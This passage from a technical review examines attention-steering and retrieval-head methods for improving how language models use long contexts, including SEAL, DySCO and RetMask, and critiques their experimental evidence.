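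Some of the gain may come from tuning the steering factor. Wang and colleagues tried six values, from 0.01 to 0.9, and kept the one that scored best for each model on the needle test. They don't mention using separate needle prompts to choose it, and the best of six scores can slightly beat the baseline even if steering does nothing. Steering made almost no difference on QuAC and DROP, which are fairer tests in this respect because the factor was chosen on a different task.

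Wang and colleagues also report no results for randomly chosen heads. If steering one random head in each layer raised the 13B model's recall by the same amount, the gain would not be evidence that context retrieval heads play a special role. It would also be useful to test steering without the template, since the 13B model missed about 4% of the needle's keywords even on plain text and so had room to improve. If steering helped as much there, it would be a general aid to retrieval, and the recovery would not show that lost attention explained the template's effect. They acknowledge that the change in attention may not fully explain the bias between user and assistant text.

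The choice of models made a clear result less likely. Steering requires customising the attention calculation for different heads and layers. Several efficient attention implementations don't support this, so the test covered only two models with contexts of about 4,000 tokens. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which lost nearly 15 points of recall with the template, would have been a much better candidate.

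### Three later approaches

More recent methods don't treat all user text alike. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) trains small changes to heads' queries and keys so that the heads favour relevant passages. *SEAL* (Lee, Seok and colleagues, 2025) learns how much to amplify or weaken each head's output. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a few retrieval heads to pick out important tokens at every step, then steers all the heads towards those tokens.

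| Method | What it changes | Heads changed | Text it favours | When it chooses the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Attention weights | 25 to 153, chosen by effect | A passage marked by the user | Before the model runs |
| Wang and colleagues | Attention weights | One in each layer | All user tokens | Before the model runs |
| Focus directions | Queries and keys | Usually 10 or 20, chosen by attention to labelled passages | Text that resembles relevant passages in training | As the heads compute attention |
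| SEAL | Head outputs | All | No particular text | Never |
| DySCO | Attention weights | All | Tokens that QR heads attend to | At every generated token |

### Steering towards the right passage

The project on focus directions began with a case in which the relevant passage was known. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct received a question with 20 documents, only one of which was labelled as containing the answer. The project changed how much attention the model's contextual heads gave to that document. The formula it used, split-softmax, changes a head's attention mass on the document from $m$ to $m^\tau$. At $\tau = 0.1$, a mass of 0.209, the average for the top-ranked head, becomes 0.855.

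Steering the top 20 contextual heads, 3% of the total, raised accuracy from 0.59 to 0.916. The model scored 0.847 when it received the relevant document alone, so steering did more than cancel out the distraction. This may be because the extra attention made the model more likely to quote the document's exact words. Reducing attention lowered accuracy to as low as 0.320, close to the 0.276 the model scored without the document.

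Unlike the Llama-2 test, this experiment included a control that steered random heads. Steering fewer than 20 of them at $\tau = 0.3$ improved accuracy by less than 0.3 points, and steering 50 lowered it. The effect therefore depends on which heads are steered. This is good evidence that a model can answer wrongly because a small group of heads gives too little attention to the right passage.

In ordinary use nobody has labelled the right passage, so the project looked for a change that would work without labels. For each head it trained one vector to add to the queries and another to add to the keys, with the aim of maximising attention to the relevant document. With vectors $d_Q$ and $d_K$ and a strength $s$, the attention calculation uses

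$$(q_t + s\,d_Q) \cdot (k_j + s\,d_K)$$

in place of the usual product of query and key. The vectors are the same for every input, but the product still depends on the text at each position, so a head can favour some passages over others.

On new questions of the same kind, steering 20 heads at a strength of 0.3 worked best, raising accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%. This gain was about a quarter of the gain from steering with labels, although the comparison is a little harsh because some of the supposedly irrelevant documents contained a reasonable answer. Most of the extra attention came from the attention sink. Attention to the irrelevant documents stayed the same or rose slightly.

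Steering too strongly reduced accuracy. With the same 20 heads, it dropped to 45.8% at a strength of 1.0, and with 100 heads it dropped to 3.1%. Strong intervention also raised attention to the most distracting document, so the heads no longer favoured the right passage by much.

The gains mostly disappeared on other tasks. The project tested the same vectors on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks that includes needle tests, question answering, reranking and learning from many examples. The table shows how many percentage points the overall score changed when the vectors were applied to ten heads at a strength of 0.2.

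| Model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.33 | +0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.28 | −1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.07 | +0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.41 | +0.71 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | +0.03 | −0.07 |

Steering these heads changes the average score by about 0.1 points. Some tasks improved much more. For example, the Qwen instruction model went from 48% to 63% on a 64,000-token test with several competing needles.

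Focus directions improved 34 of 48 average scores for task categories with either a positive or a negative strength. The paper cites this count as a sign of broader usefulness, but it is no evidence that focus directions help in general, because each baseline was compared with four settings (two strengths, each with 10 or 20 heads). If all five scores differed only by chance, at least one setting would beat the baseline about four-fifths of the time, or in roughly 38 of the 48 categories. That number would be somewhat lower if scores under the four settings tended to rise and fall together.

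### Changing how strongly heads write

Lee and colleagues first removed one head at a time from LongChat-7B, a model with a 32,000-token context, and tested whether it could find a number in a long list of labelled lines. Removing some heads lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points or more, as expected of retrieval heads, but removing others raised it by a similar amount.

So some heads interfere with retrieval. When Lee and colleagues weakened the heads whose removal had helped, multiplying their outputs by 0.9, accuracy at 31,000 tokens rose from 32% to 56%. Accuracy rose further when they also multiplied the outputs of the helpful heads by 1.1.

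One error shows how this can happen. The correct number was 24819, but the model answered 24856. Just after "248", some heads raised the score of "5" more than others raised the score of "1". The model's output still had a visible peak at "1", so it had found at least part of the right information. Rescaling the heads reduced the support for "5" and increased the support for "1".

Testing heads one at a time is slow, so SEAL learns the scaling factors by training on 50 artificial examples in the format of the target task. One version, SEAL-H, learns one factor for each head, or 1,024 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Another, SEAL-C, learns one for each value in each head's output, or about 131,000. The table gives scores in percent.

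| Model and test | Original | SEAL-H | SEAL-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B, labelled lines, 31,000 tokens | 32 | 80 | 88 |
| Vicuna-13B, labelled lines, 16,000 tokens | 42 | 94 | 94 |
| Mistral-7B, labelled lines, 31,000 tokens | 94 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, most common words, 32,000 tokens | 2.6 | 95.8 | 99.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, most common words, 64,000 tokens | 0.1 | 21.8 | 95.7 |
| LongChat-7B, questions on one document | 31.87 | 33.25 | 35.46 |
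| LongChat-7B, questions on several documents | 23.29 | 26.05 | 31.27 |

These gains are far larger than those in the Llama-2 test. Tuning took less than an hour, and the model runs as fast as before because the learned factors can be multiplied into its existing weights. LongChat-7B's score on the MMLU exam questions fell only slightly, from 42.53 before tuning to 42.17 with SEAL-C.

However, SEAL trains on the format of the test, so some of the gain may come from learning how to respond to that format. Lee and colleagues checked this by giving LongChat-7B a worked example in the prompt. At 28,000 tokens, this raised its accuracy on labelled lines from 38% to 50%, while SEAL raised it to 94%. A single example is a weak substitute for training on 50 examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better retrieval.

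Factors learned on one task also had limited use on others. Those for finding the most common words helped with a similar word-frequency task, and vice versa, but neither set transferred well to tracking the values of variables. The document questions are a better test of generality, because the tuning examples came from a separate set of trivia questions. SEAL-C raised the score on MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts, from 14.49 to 22.93, but lowered the score on NarrativeQA from 20.66 to 19.59.

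The scaling experiments suggest that retrieval depends on a balance among many heads. *AdaRoPE* (2026) supports this with a related method that adjusts positional encoding and attention sharpness separately for each head. Restoring the original settings one head at a time made almost no difference for most heads. It mattered much more for a few, including the top retrieval head. But even the largest single effect was modest compared with the method's total gain, so that gain must come from adjusting many heads together.

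### Choosing the text at every step

Ye and colleagues studied failures on tasks where a model has to look up something new at each step. In their path-traversal task, the prompt lists connections between points, and the model must follow them from a start to a destination. Every point on the route has exactly one outgoing connection, so the model only has to find the current point's line, write down the next point, and repeat.

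As the list grew longer, Qwen3-8B's single-step accuracy fell from over 90% to about 20%. Its QR heads still ranked the correct connection among the top 5% at most steps, but the share of their attention on it dropped sharply. Gollapudi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in BlockSearch, at least at first.

DySCO uses the ranking to restore the lost mass. Before generating each token, it goes through three stages:

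1. It runs the model far enough to reach the QR heads, averages their attention weights, and blends the result with that of earlier steps.
2. It ranks all the tokens so far by this average and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 95% or 97.5% of the total, up to a maximum of 8,192 tokens.
3. It adds $\log \beta$, with $\beta$ greater than 1, to the query-key products of the selected tokens in every head, and runs the whole model to produce the next token.

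The third stage is PASTA's formula in another form, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. The important difference is that DySCO uses the attention of one group of heads to choose where to steer the others. In the four-head example, head C can find the needle but head D cannot. Suppose C's attention leads DySCO to favour everything except the irrelevant context, with $\beta = 10$. The table compares the effect on D with the effects of the other kinds of steering.

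| Head D's attention | First token | Response prefix | Question | Needle | Other context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| All user tokens favoured | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Tokens favoured because of head C | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Needle alone favoured | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

Favouring all user tokens makes D attend even more to irrelevant text. Following C instead nearly triples D's attention to the needle and removes most of its attention to the irrelevant text. D still puts a large share of its attention on the first token, so it can stay relatively inactive.

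DySCO can steer every head without the damage that Zhang and colleagues saw when they did so, possibly because it selects a much larger set of tokens. That set can include the model's own earlier output and probably includes the attention sink. Zhang and colleagues favoured a single instruction and cut the weight on everything else to a hundredth before rescaling.

On path traversal, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy at 16,000 tokens from 19% to 33%, and Qwen3-32B's at 32,000 tokens from 21% to 33%. Qwen3-8B failed almost completely at 32,000 tokens, and DySCO raised its accuracy only from 1% to 2%.

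With 128,000-token inputs, Qwen3-8B gained 6.7 points on LongBench v2, which requires several steps of reasoning over realistic texts, and 3.5 points on CLIPPER, the test of claims about books. It also gained 3.5 points on MRCR, which requires finding one conversation among many similar ones, but Ye and colleagues had used MRCR to choose the method's settings. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answering without written reasoning, improved from 46% to 52% on HotpotQA and by 1 to 1.4 points on three other tests.

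Ye and colleagues also tested whether the choice of heads and the repeated selection mattered. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores, with those for a multiple-choice test on long documents in the last column.

| How the favoured tokens were chosen | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | Path traversal, 16,000 tokens | Multiple choice, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.4 | 19 | 61 |
| By random heads, at every step | 47.0 | 20 | 63 |
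| By QR heads, once at the start | 47.5 | 23 | 64 |
| By QR heads, at every step | 51.2 | 33 | 66 |

On path traversal, nearly all the gain depended on using QR heads and choosing again at every step, as one would expect when each step needs a different line of the prompt. The other two columns are less clear, because random heads provided almost half of the gain on LongBench v2 and two of the five points on the multiple-choice test.

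Ye and colleagues suggest that random heads still carry a weak retrieval signal. Another possibility is that making attention less diffuse helps by itself, since sharpening all heads equally, without selecting any tokens, also improved Qwen3-8B on LongBench v2, though this simpler method was less consistent across tests. The LongBench v2 subset had only 264 questions, so a difference of 3.6 points corresponds to ten questions at most.

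DySCO makes generation slower because the model runs partway through its layers an extra time for each token. With 100,000 tokens of input, Qwen3-8B's speed fell from 6.1 to 3.6 tokens per second. Total computation rises by only about 4% to 6% when the model generates 8,000 tokens from a very long input, because most of the computation goes into reading the input, and DySCO doesn't change that step.

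It also needs access to the attention calculation, a requirement that limited the Llama-2 test too. Ye and colleagues point out that adding a constant to query-key products is compatible in principle with FlashAttention, an efficient implementation that never stores all the attention weights, but they haven't built such a version. PASTA's formula can also be written as an added constant, so the experiment on context retrieval heads could probably be repeated on longer contexts with suitable software.

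### Does steering harm reasoning?

Wang and colleagues conclude from the DROP results that emphasising user tokens may impair other abilities. The scores fell by only 0.06 and 0.36 points, which is weak evidence for any harm. Harm is plausible because their steering also reduces attention to the part of the answer the model has already written, and a model adding several numbers might need those intermediate results. But DROP answers are short, and the experiment did not test whether the errors came from losing track of earlier steps.

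The gains from DySCO on LongBench v2 and path traversal show that steering doesn't inherently harm reasoning. Its effect depends on whether the favoured text includes everything the model needs at that moment. Favouring a JSON instruction helped GPT-J with the format but made its answers worse, because the facts were elsewhere in the prompt. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (2026) describes a method for conversations between several AI agents that guards against this. It steers attention towards relevant sentences from earlier messages, but always favours the current question as well, so that the older messages don't outweigh it.

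Steering meant for other purposes can also harm retrieval. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studied activation steering, which changes a model's internal vectors to produce a behaviour such as putting responses in quotation marks. The unsteered model found needles almost perfectly at every length tested, but with ordinary activation steering its accuracy fell sharply beyond 4,000 tokens. A variant designed to leave attention patterns intact reduced accuracy much less, which suggests that disturbed attention caused the loss.

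Steering can improve little on short inputs that a model already handles well, and it can make results worse. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend DySCO for long inputs and suggest turning it off for short ones. The case for user-token steering is the weakest of these methods, because it was tested mainly where recall was already above 90% and it boosts the answer no more than everything around it.

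## Can these heads guide training?

Unlike steering, which has to run every time a model answers, training could change the model once. Wang and colleagues measure attention to find training examples that depend on the user's text, then mark those examples with a special token. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) disable a model's retrieval heads to produce worse answers, then train the intact model to avoid such answers.

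### Marking examples that depend on the user's text

Instruction data mixes questions whose answers are in the user's text with questions the model can answer from memory. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on questions the model can answer from memory makes it learn to neglect the text. If a token marks the questions whose answers are in the text, the model can learn to rely on the text when it sees the token, without learning to do so for every question.

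They choose which examples to mark using the data score described earlier, which they call the context-dependency score. For each response token, it takes the largest attention mass that any head in layer 15 gives to the user's instructions so far, then averages these values over the response. The table gives invented values for two responses of three tokens each.

| Response | Largest mass, token 1 | Largest mass, token 2 | Largest mass, token 3 | Score |
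|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closing time taken from the user's text | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| A capital city recalled from training | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Only the first response exceeds the threshold of 0.6, so Wang and colleagues would add the indicator token to the end of its instruction. They then fine-tune a base model in the usual way. Afterwards, a user can add the token to any request that should rely on the supplied text.

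One small model, a TinyLlama fine-tuned on ShareGPT, scores all the training data. This takes little compute, but it fits poorly with the paper's argument that context dependence varies between models. Llama-3-8B probably stores many facts in its weights that TinyLlama has to get from the context, so it may not need the context for some of the marked examples.

The table shows the share of instructions that pass at each threshold.

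| Dataset | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 14% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| UltraChat | 22% | 18% | 14% | 11% |
| WizardLM | 34% | 23% | 13% | 6% |

Wang and colleagues take these low shares as evidence that the training data causes the bias. But the share at 0.6 doesn't predict how well a model retrieves after ordinary fine-tuning. WizardLM has the highest share, yet Llama-2-7B recalled 73.75% of the needle after training on WizardLM and 98.50% after training on UltraChat, even though the WizardLM model was tested on much shorter contexts. At 0.8, ranking the datasets by share gives the same order as ranking them by recall, but three datasets are too few to establish a relationship.

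### Gains and exceptions

Wang and colleagues trained three models on each dataset, with and without the indicator. In the table, the first number is for ordinary fine-tuning and the second is for training with the indicator. SQuAD is a reading-comprehension test whose answers appear in the passage. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to give answers to general requests a score out of 10.

| Training data | Model | Needle recall, % | SQuAD, % | MT-Bench |
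|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | TinyLlama | 98.46 → 99.21 | 59.73 → 62.05 | 3.73 → 3.74 |
| ShareGPT | Llama-2-7B | 33.78 → 70.07 | 76.78 → 79.09 | 6.49 → 5.74 |
| ShareGPT | Llama-3-8B | 89.57 → 94.04 | 83.06 → 84.80 | 7.44 → 7.16 |
| UltraChat | TinyLlama | 100 → 100 | 73.03 → 74.47 | 3.90 → 4.11 |
| UltraChat | Llama-2-7B | 98.50 → 97.25 | 83.81 → 85.76 | 5.71 → 5.81 |
| UltraChat | Llama-3-8B | 100 → 100 | 85.12 → 86.28 | 7.24 → 6.85 |
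| WizardLM | TinyLlama | 92.50 → 99.25 | 60.51 → 63.39 | 4.28 → 4.30 |
| WizardLM | Llama-2-7B | 73.75 → 92.54 | 82.89 → 83.13 | 5.78 → 6.23 |
| WizardLM | Llama-3-8B | 98.46 → 98.71 | 88.25 → 88.53 | 7.11 → 7.53 |

The most consistent evidence for the method comes from SQuAD, where scores rose in all nine cases, though by only 1.6 points on average. Scores on QuAC rose in eight cases, by about a point on average, while DROP scores hardly changed.

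The largest gain on the needle-in-a-haystack test was for Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on ShareGPT, partly because ordinary fine-tuning on that dataset did so badly. Switching to UltraChat, with no token, helped much more than adding the token to ShareGPT training.

In the NeurIPS abstract, Wang and colleagues write that their method doesn't compromise general instruction following. This is true on average, since the nine MT-Bench changes almost cancel out. But the Llama-2-7B model with the largest needle gain also had the largest MT-Bench loss, 0.75 points, and Llama-3-8B's scores fell on two of the three datasets. A developer choosing a model for general use would care more about these cases than about the average.

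Those losses may be avoidable, because the tests added the token to every request, including MT-Bench requests with no document to consult. Testing the same models without the token would show whether users can keep normal performance on general requests by leaving it out.

### Does the token teach a style?

A model can learn to associate a token with anything that the selected group of examples it is attached to have in common. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may include unintended styles, especially when the group is small and unlike the rest of the data.

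Length is one likely difference. The selected instructions tend to be longer, and a long response could lower the score because its later tokens have more of the response itself to attend to. The marked examples may therefore include many long requests with short, direct answers.

Answering more directly would help a model in these reading tests even if it used the context no better than before. Wang and colleagues kept only the first complete sentence of each response and checked whether it contained the correct answer. A model that opens with a general remark can fail even if it found the right passage. But directness could lower MT-Bench ratings, which take depth, creativity and detail into account.

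The threshold experiment gives limited evidence about style. Wang and colleagues trained TinyLlama with three thresholds and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Threshold | SQuAD | QuAC | DROP | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marking | 59.18 | 11.30 | 27.39 | 3.725 |
| 0.5 | 62.07 | 12.70 | 28.72 | 4.075 |
| 0.6 | 61.44 | 12.90 | 27.84 | 3.825 |
| 0.7 | 61.60 | 12.90 | 27.86 | 3.675 |

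The reading scores improve at every threshold, so the method doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.6. The MT-Bench scores fall as the threshold rises, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a stricter threshold selects examples that differ more from the rest. That would fit a style effect, but the trend is weak. The setup at 0.6 appears to be the same as the TinyLlama run on ShareGPT in the main results, because the DROP scores are identical. But the MT-Bench score is 3.825 here and 3.7375 there, and the difference in MT-Bench scores between thresholds 0.6 and 0.7 is not much larger than that gap.

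A better test would attach the token to examples with the same instruction and response lengths but low context-dependency scores. If SQuAD scores improved just as much, the attention score would be contributing little. It would also help to measure attention on identical prompts with and without the token. Wang and colleagues write that trained models attend more to the user's text when the token is present, but they report only task scores for these models.

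A developer could also use two models instead of one with a token. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026; a different group from SEAL's developers) found that training with supplied documents made models attend more to those documents and rely less on memory. Sending each request to either a model trained with documents or one trained without them was more robust than using one model trained on a mixture. An indicator token is meant to achieve a similar separation with fewer resources, but someone still has to decide which requests need the token.

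### Learning from answers without retrieval heads

Token marking can also use examples made by disabling retrieval heads. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) first masked heads with high copy scores in Llama-2 models and found that long answers became less faithful to the supplied documents. Masking other heads at random had no significant effect. The errors resembled those the models made naturally, and missing information was the most common type.

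Huang and colleagues therefore masked the top 100 heads to generate unfaithful answers for training. One control token marked the faithful answers and another marked the unfaithful ones. When the trained model answers a question, it computes next-token scores with each control token, then combines them as

$$1.2 \times \text{faithful score} - 0.2 \times \text{unfaithful score}$$

The change in decoding lowers the score of words that are particularly likely in an unfaithful answer. On five sets of long-form questions, the average faithfulness score for Llama-2-7B was 82.35, compared with 72.98 after ordinary fine-tuning. This gain comes from the new examples, the tokens and the change in decoding together. Answers matched the human-approved ones less well on three of the five datasets, so some of the faithfulness may come from leaving things out.

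Ma and Okazaki's method, RetMask, needs neither control tokens nor a change in decoding. It has three stages:

1. Find heads with high copy scores in needle tests of up to 5,000 tokens.
2. Give the model ordinary instructions and collect two answers to each, one from the intact model and one with those heads disabled.
3. Train the intact model to prefer its own answer.

In one example, the instruction was to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, and it included the company's address. With the retrieval heads disabled, the model shortened the company's name to "Chengdu" and left out part of the street name. When other heads were disabled instead, it reproduced both correctly.

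The final stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer to an instruction and $y_l$ the rejected one, training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the change in the log-probability of answer $y$ since training began, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far training may move the model from the original. Before training, $r$ is zero for both answers, so the loss is 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626.

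The number of disabled heads has to be moderate. Ma and Okazaki disabled 40 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With more than 60 disabled, its score on a mathematics test collapsed, and the model would learn little from answers generated that way beyond avoiding nonsense.

### How much of the gain comes from retrieval heads?

Ma and Okazaki tested four models on HELMET, the set of long-context tasks used earlier for focus directions. As a control, they repeated the training with rejected answers from models with the same number of other heads disabled. The table gives average scores at the longest input tested.

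| Model | Input tokens | Before training | Other heads disabled | Retrieval heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 128,000 | 46.40 | 47.19 | 48.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 128,000 | 44.73 | 45.48 | 45.62 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 64,000 | 25.00 | 23.18 | 25.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 64,000 | 35.07 | 34.34 | 35.54 |

RetMask improved all four models, but only Llama improved substantially. About a third of Llama's 2.28-point gain also appeared in the control, so 1.49 points depend on disabling retrieval heads in particular. For Qwen3, the difference between RetMask and the control was only 0.14 points.

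Llama's results by task show where the difference comes from.

| Task | Before training | Other heads disabled | Retrieval heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | 95.13 | 96.69 | 95.44 |
| Questions with retrieved passages | 58.58 | 59.00 | 59.71 |
| Answers with citations | 3.09 | 3.45 | 5.25 |
| Passage reranking | 13.73 | 11.38 | 18.16 |
| Learning from many examples | 83.80 | 84.28 | 84.92 |
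| Questions on long documents | 42.69 | 40.93 | 43.84 |
| Summarisation | 27.81 | 34.62 | 33.45 |

Summarisation improved most with RetMask, but it improved even more in the control, so that gain has little to do with retrieval heads. Reranking accounts for nearly two thirds of RetMask's advantage over the control. The paper's 70% improvement in citations is a rise from 3.09 to 5.25 out of 100, so the model is still very bad at citing.

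Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point are hard to interpret. A second dataset of conversations adds support for the Llama result. Training on it raised the average to 48.83, compared with 47.34 for the control, and reranking again accounted for most of the difference.

Qwen3's results are less clear. Ma and Okazaki report that disabling randomly chosen heads, which could include retrieval heads, beat RetMask by 0.24 points at 128,000 tokens. Their main table gives this control a score of 45.86, but an appendix gives 45.37, and the seven task scores listed there average 44.89. If 44.89 is correct, RetMask was ahead by 0.73 points.

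Fine-tuning Llama only on its own preferred answers lowered its score at 128,000 tokens to 37.34, so the contrast with the rejected answers matters. The instructions averaged just 64 tokens and the answers 495, so a model can improve on very long inputs without seeing any in this stage of training.

RetMask also beat LongReward, a method in which another language model judges the answers. With the same number of training pairs, though, the difference at 128,000 tokens was only 0.18 points, and LongReward did slightly better at 64,000. RetMask's main practical advantage is that it can produce hundreds of thousands of pairs without paying for a judge.

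Performance on general tests mostly held up. Llama's score on a coding test fell from 0.71 to 0.68, while its score on a set of hard science questions rose from 0.25 to 0.33. The copy scores of its 40 retrieval heads rose by an average of 0.051, compared with 0.001 for its other heads. Measuring the control models the same way would show whether ordinary DPO also strengthens these heads.

### Why did Llama gain more?

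Ma and Okazaki suggest that Llama benefits most because it concentrates retrieval in fewer heads. Disabling those heads does more damage, so the two answers contrast more clearly. In the other models, the remaining heads can make up for more of the loss.

This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only four models, and Olmo-3-7B-Think's copy scores aren't comparable with the rest because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ma and Okazaki also found an implementation error in the Olmo-3 experiments. With the error fixed, RetMask does work on Olmo-3, but one appendix still describes its effect there as limited and attributes this to how the model's heads are organised.

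The choice of threshold may have contributed to the smaller gains. Each model's copy-score threshold was either 0.05 or 0.1, whichever did better on HELMET when scored with a metric that takes less compute. With 0.1, Qwen3 and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct barely improved and Olmo-3-7B-Think got worse. A gain of half a point is less convincing when the threshold was chosen on the test benchmark, although Llama improved with both thresholds.

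Imperfect detection could also weaken the contrast. Bayram compared two ways of scoring heads in OLMo-2, one based on attention at a single answer position and the other on whether heads copy answer tokens. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.54, so in a model with many weak retrieval heads, the choice of detector can considerably change which ones a researcher disables. Needle tests also favour literal copying, as Ma and Okazaki acknowledge. An obvious alternative would be to disable the heads that Gema and colleagues found by logit contribution, particularly when training models to answer in words that the document doesn't use.

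### What the two approaches assume

Wang and colleagues assume that a response depends on the user's text when some head in a middle layer attends strongly to that text. They don't test whether that head retrieves anything, but their method can tolerate many mistakes, because the score only has to sort a large dataset roughly.

Ma and Okazaki assume that disabling retrieval heads harms retrieval more than other abilities, and ablation experiments support this. Their control tests how much this difference matters for training. Llama also improved when the rejected answers came from disabling other heads, so improvement alone would not have shown that the difference matters.

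They also tested whether training data carries over between models. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen3 improved more with pairs made from its own answers than with pairs made by Llama. It gained 0.72 points with its own pairs and 0.09 with Llama's on the metric that takes less compute. At 16,000 tokens, Llama's pairs worked slightly better. A similar check would be useful for context-dependency scores, which Wang and colleagues transferred from TinyLlama to much larger models.

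Indicator training turns a base model into a chat model, while RetMask improves an existing chat model, so a developer could try both. None of the studies covered here compares them on the same model, and RetMask's results don't show whether it reduces the recall lost when a chat template is added.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Park, Choi and colleagues (*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, 2026) applied Ma and Okazaki's method to models that find objects in images from a description. They selected heads by their attention to the correct part of the image while the model wrote its answer. Masking the top 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B reduced accuracy on one test from 86.2% to 7.5%, while masking 20 random heads left it at 86.1%.

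Training with these heads masked in the rejected answers raised accuracy by an average of only 0.78 points across three tests, though masking random heads instead did worse. A group of heads can therefore be essential to a task even when this kind of training does little to improve performance. The models already scored around 80% to 90% on these tests, and the 6,000 training pairs came from the same family of datasets.

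Other projects use retrieval heads without training the model to strengthen them. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) uses five heads in each model to track how an AI agent draws on records of its earlier attempts. Masking the highest-scoring heads removed much of the benefit of those records, while masking random heads had little effect.

Retrieval heads may also matter for model design. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models of equal size that differed in the number and width of their heads. Models with fewer, wider heads retrieved better from long contexts. They had about as many retrieval heads as the others, so more of their parameters belonged to such heads. But their embeddings and feed-forward layers also adapted better during long-context training, so changes in attention don't explain the whole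 improvement.

Retrieval can also be trained without measuring any heads. *LongRLVR* (2026) has the model name the passages it needs before it answers, then rewards it for both choosing the right passages and giving the right answer. The paper argues that rewarding only the final answer gives the model too weak a signal for learning to find evidence. Like QRScore and CoRe, this method needs labels showing which passages are relevant, whereas RetMask can use ordinary unlabeled conversations.
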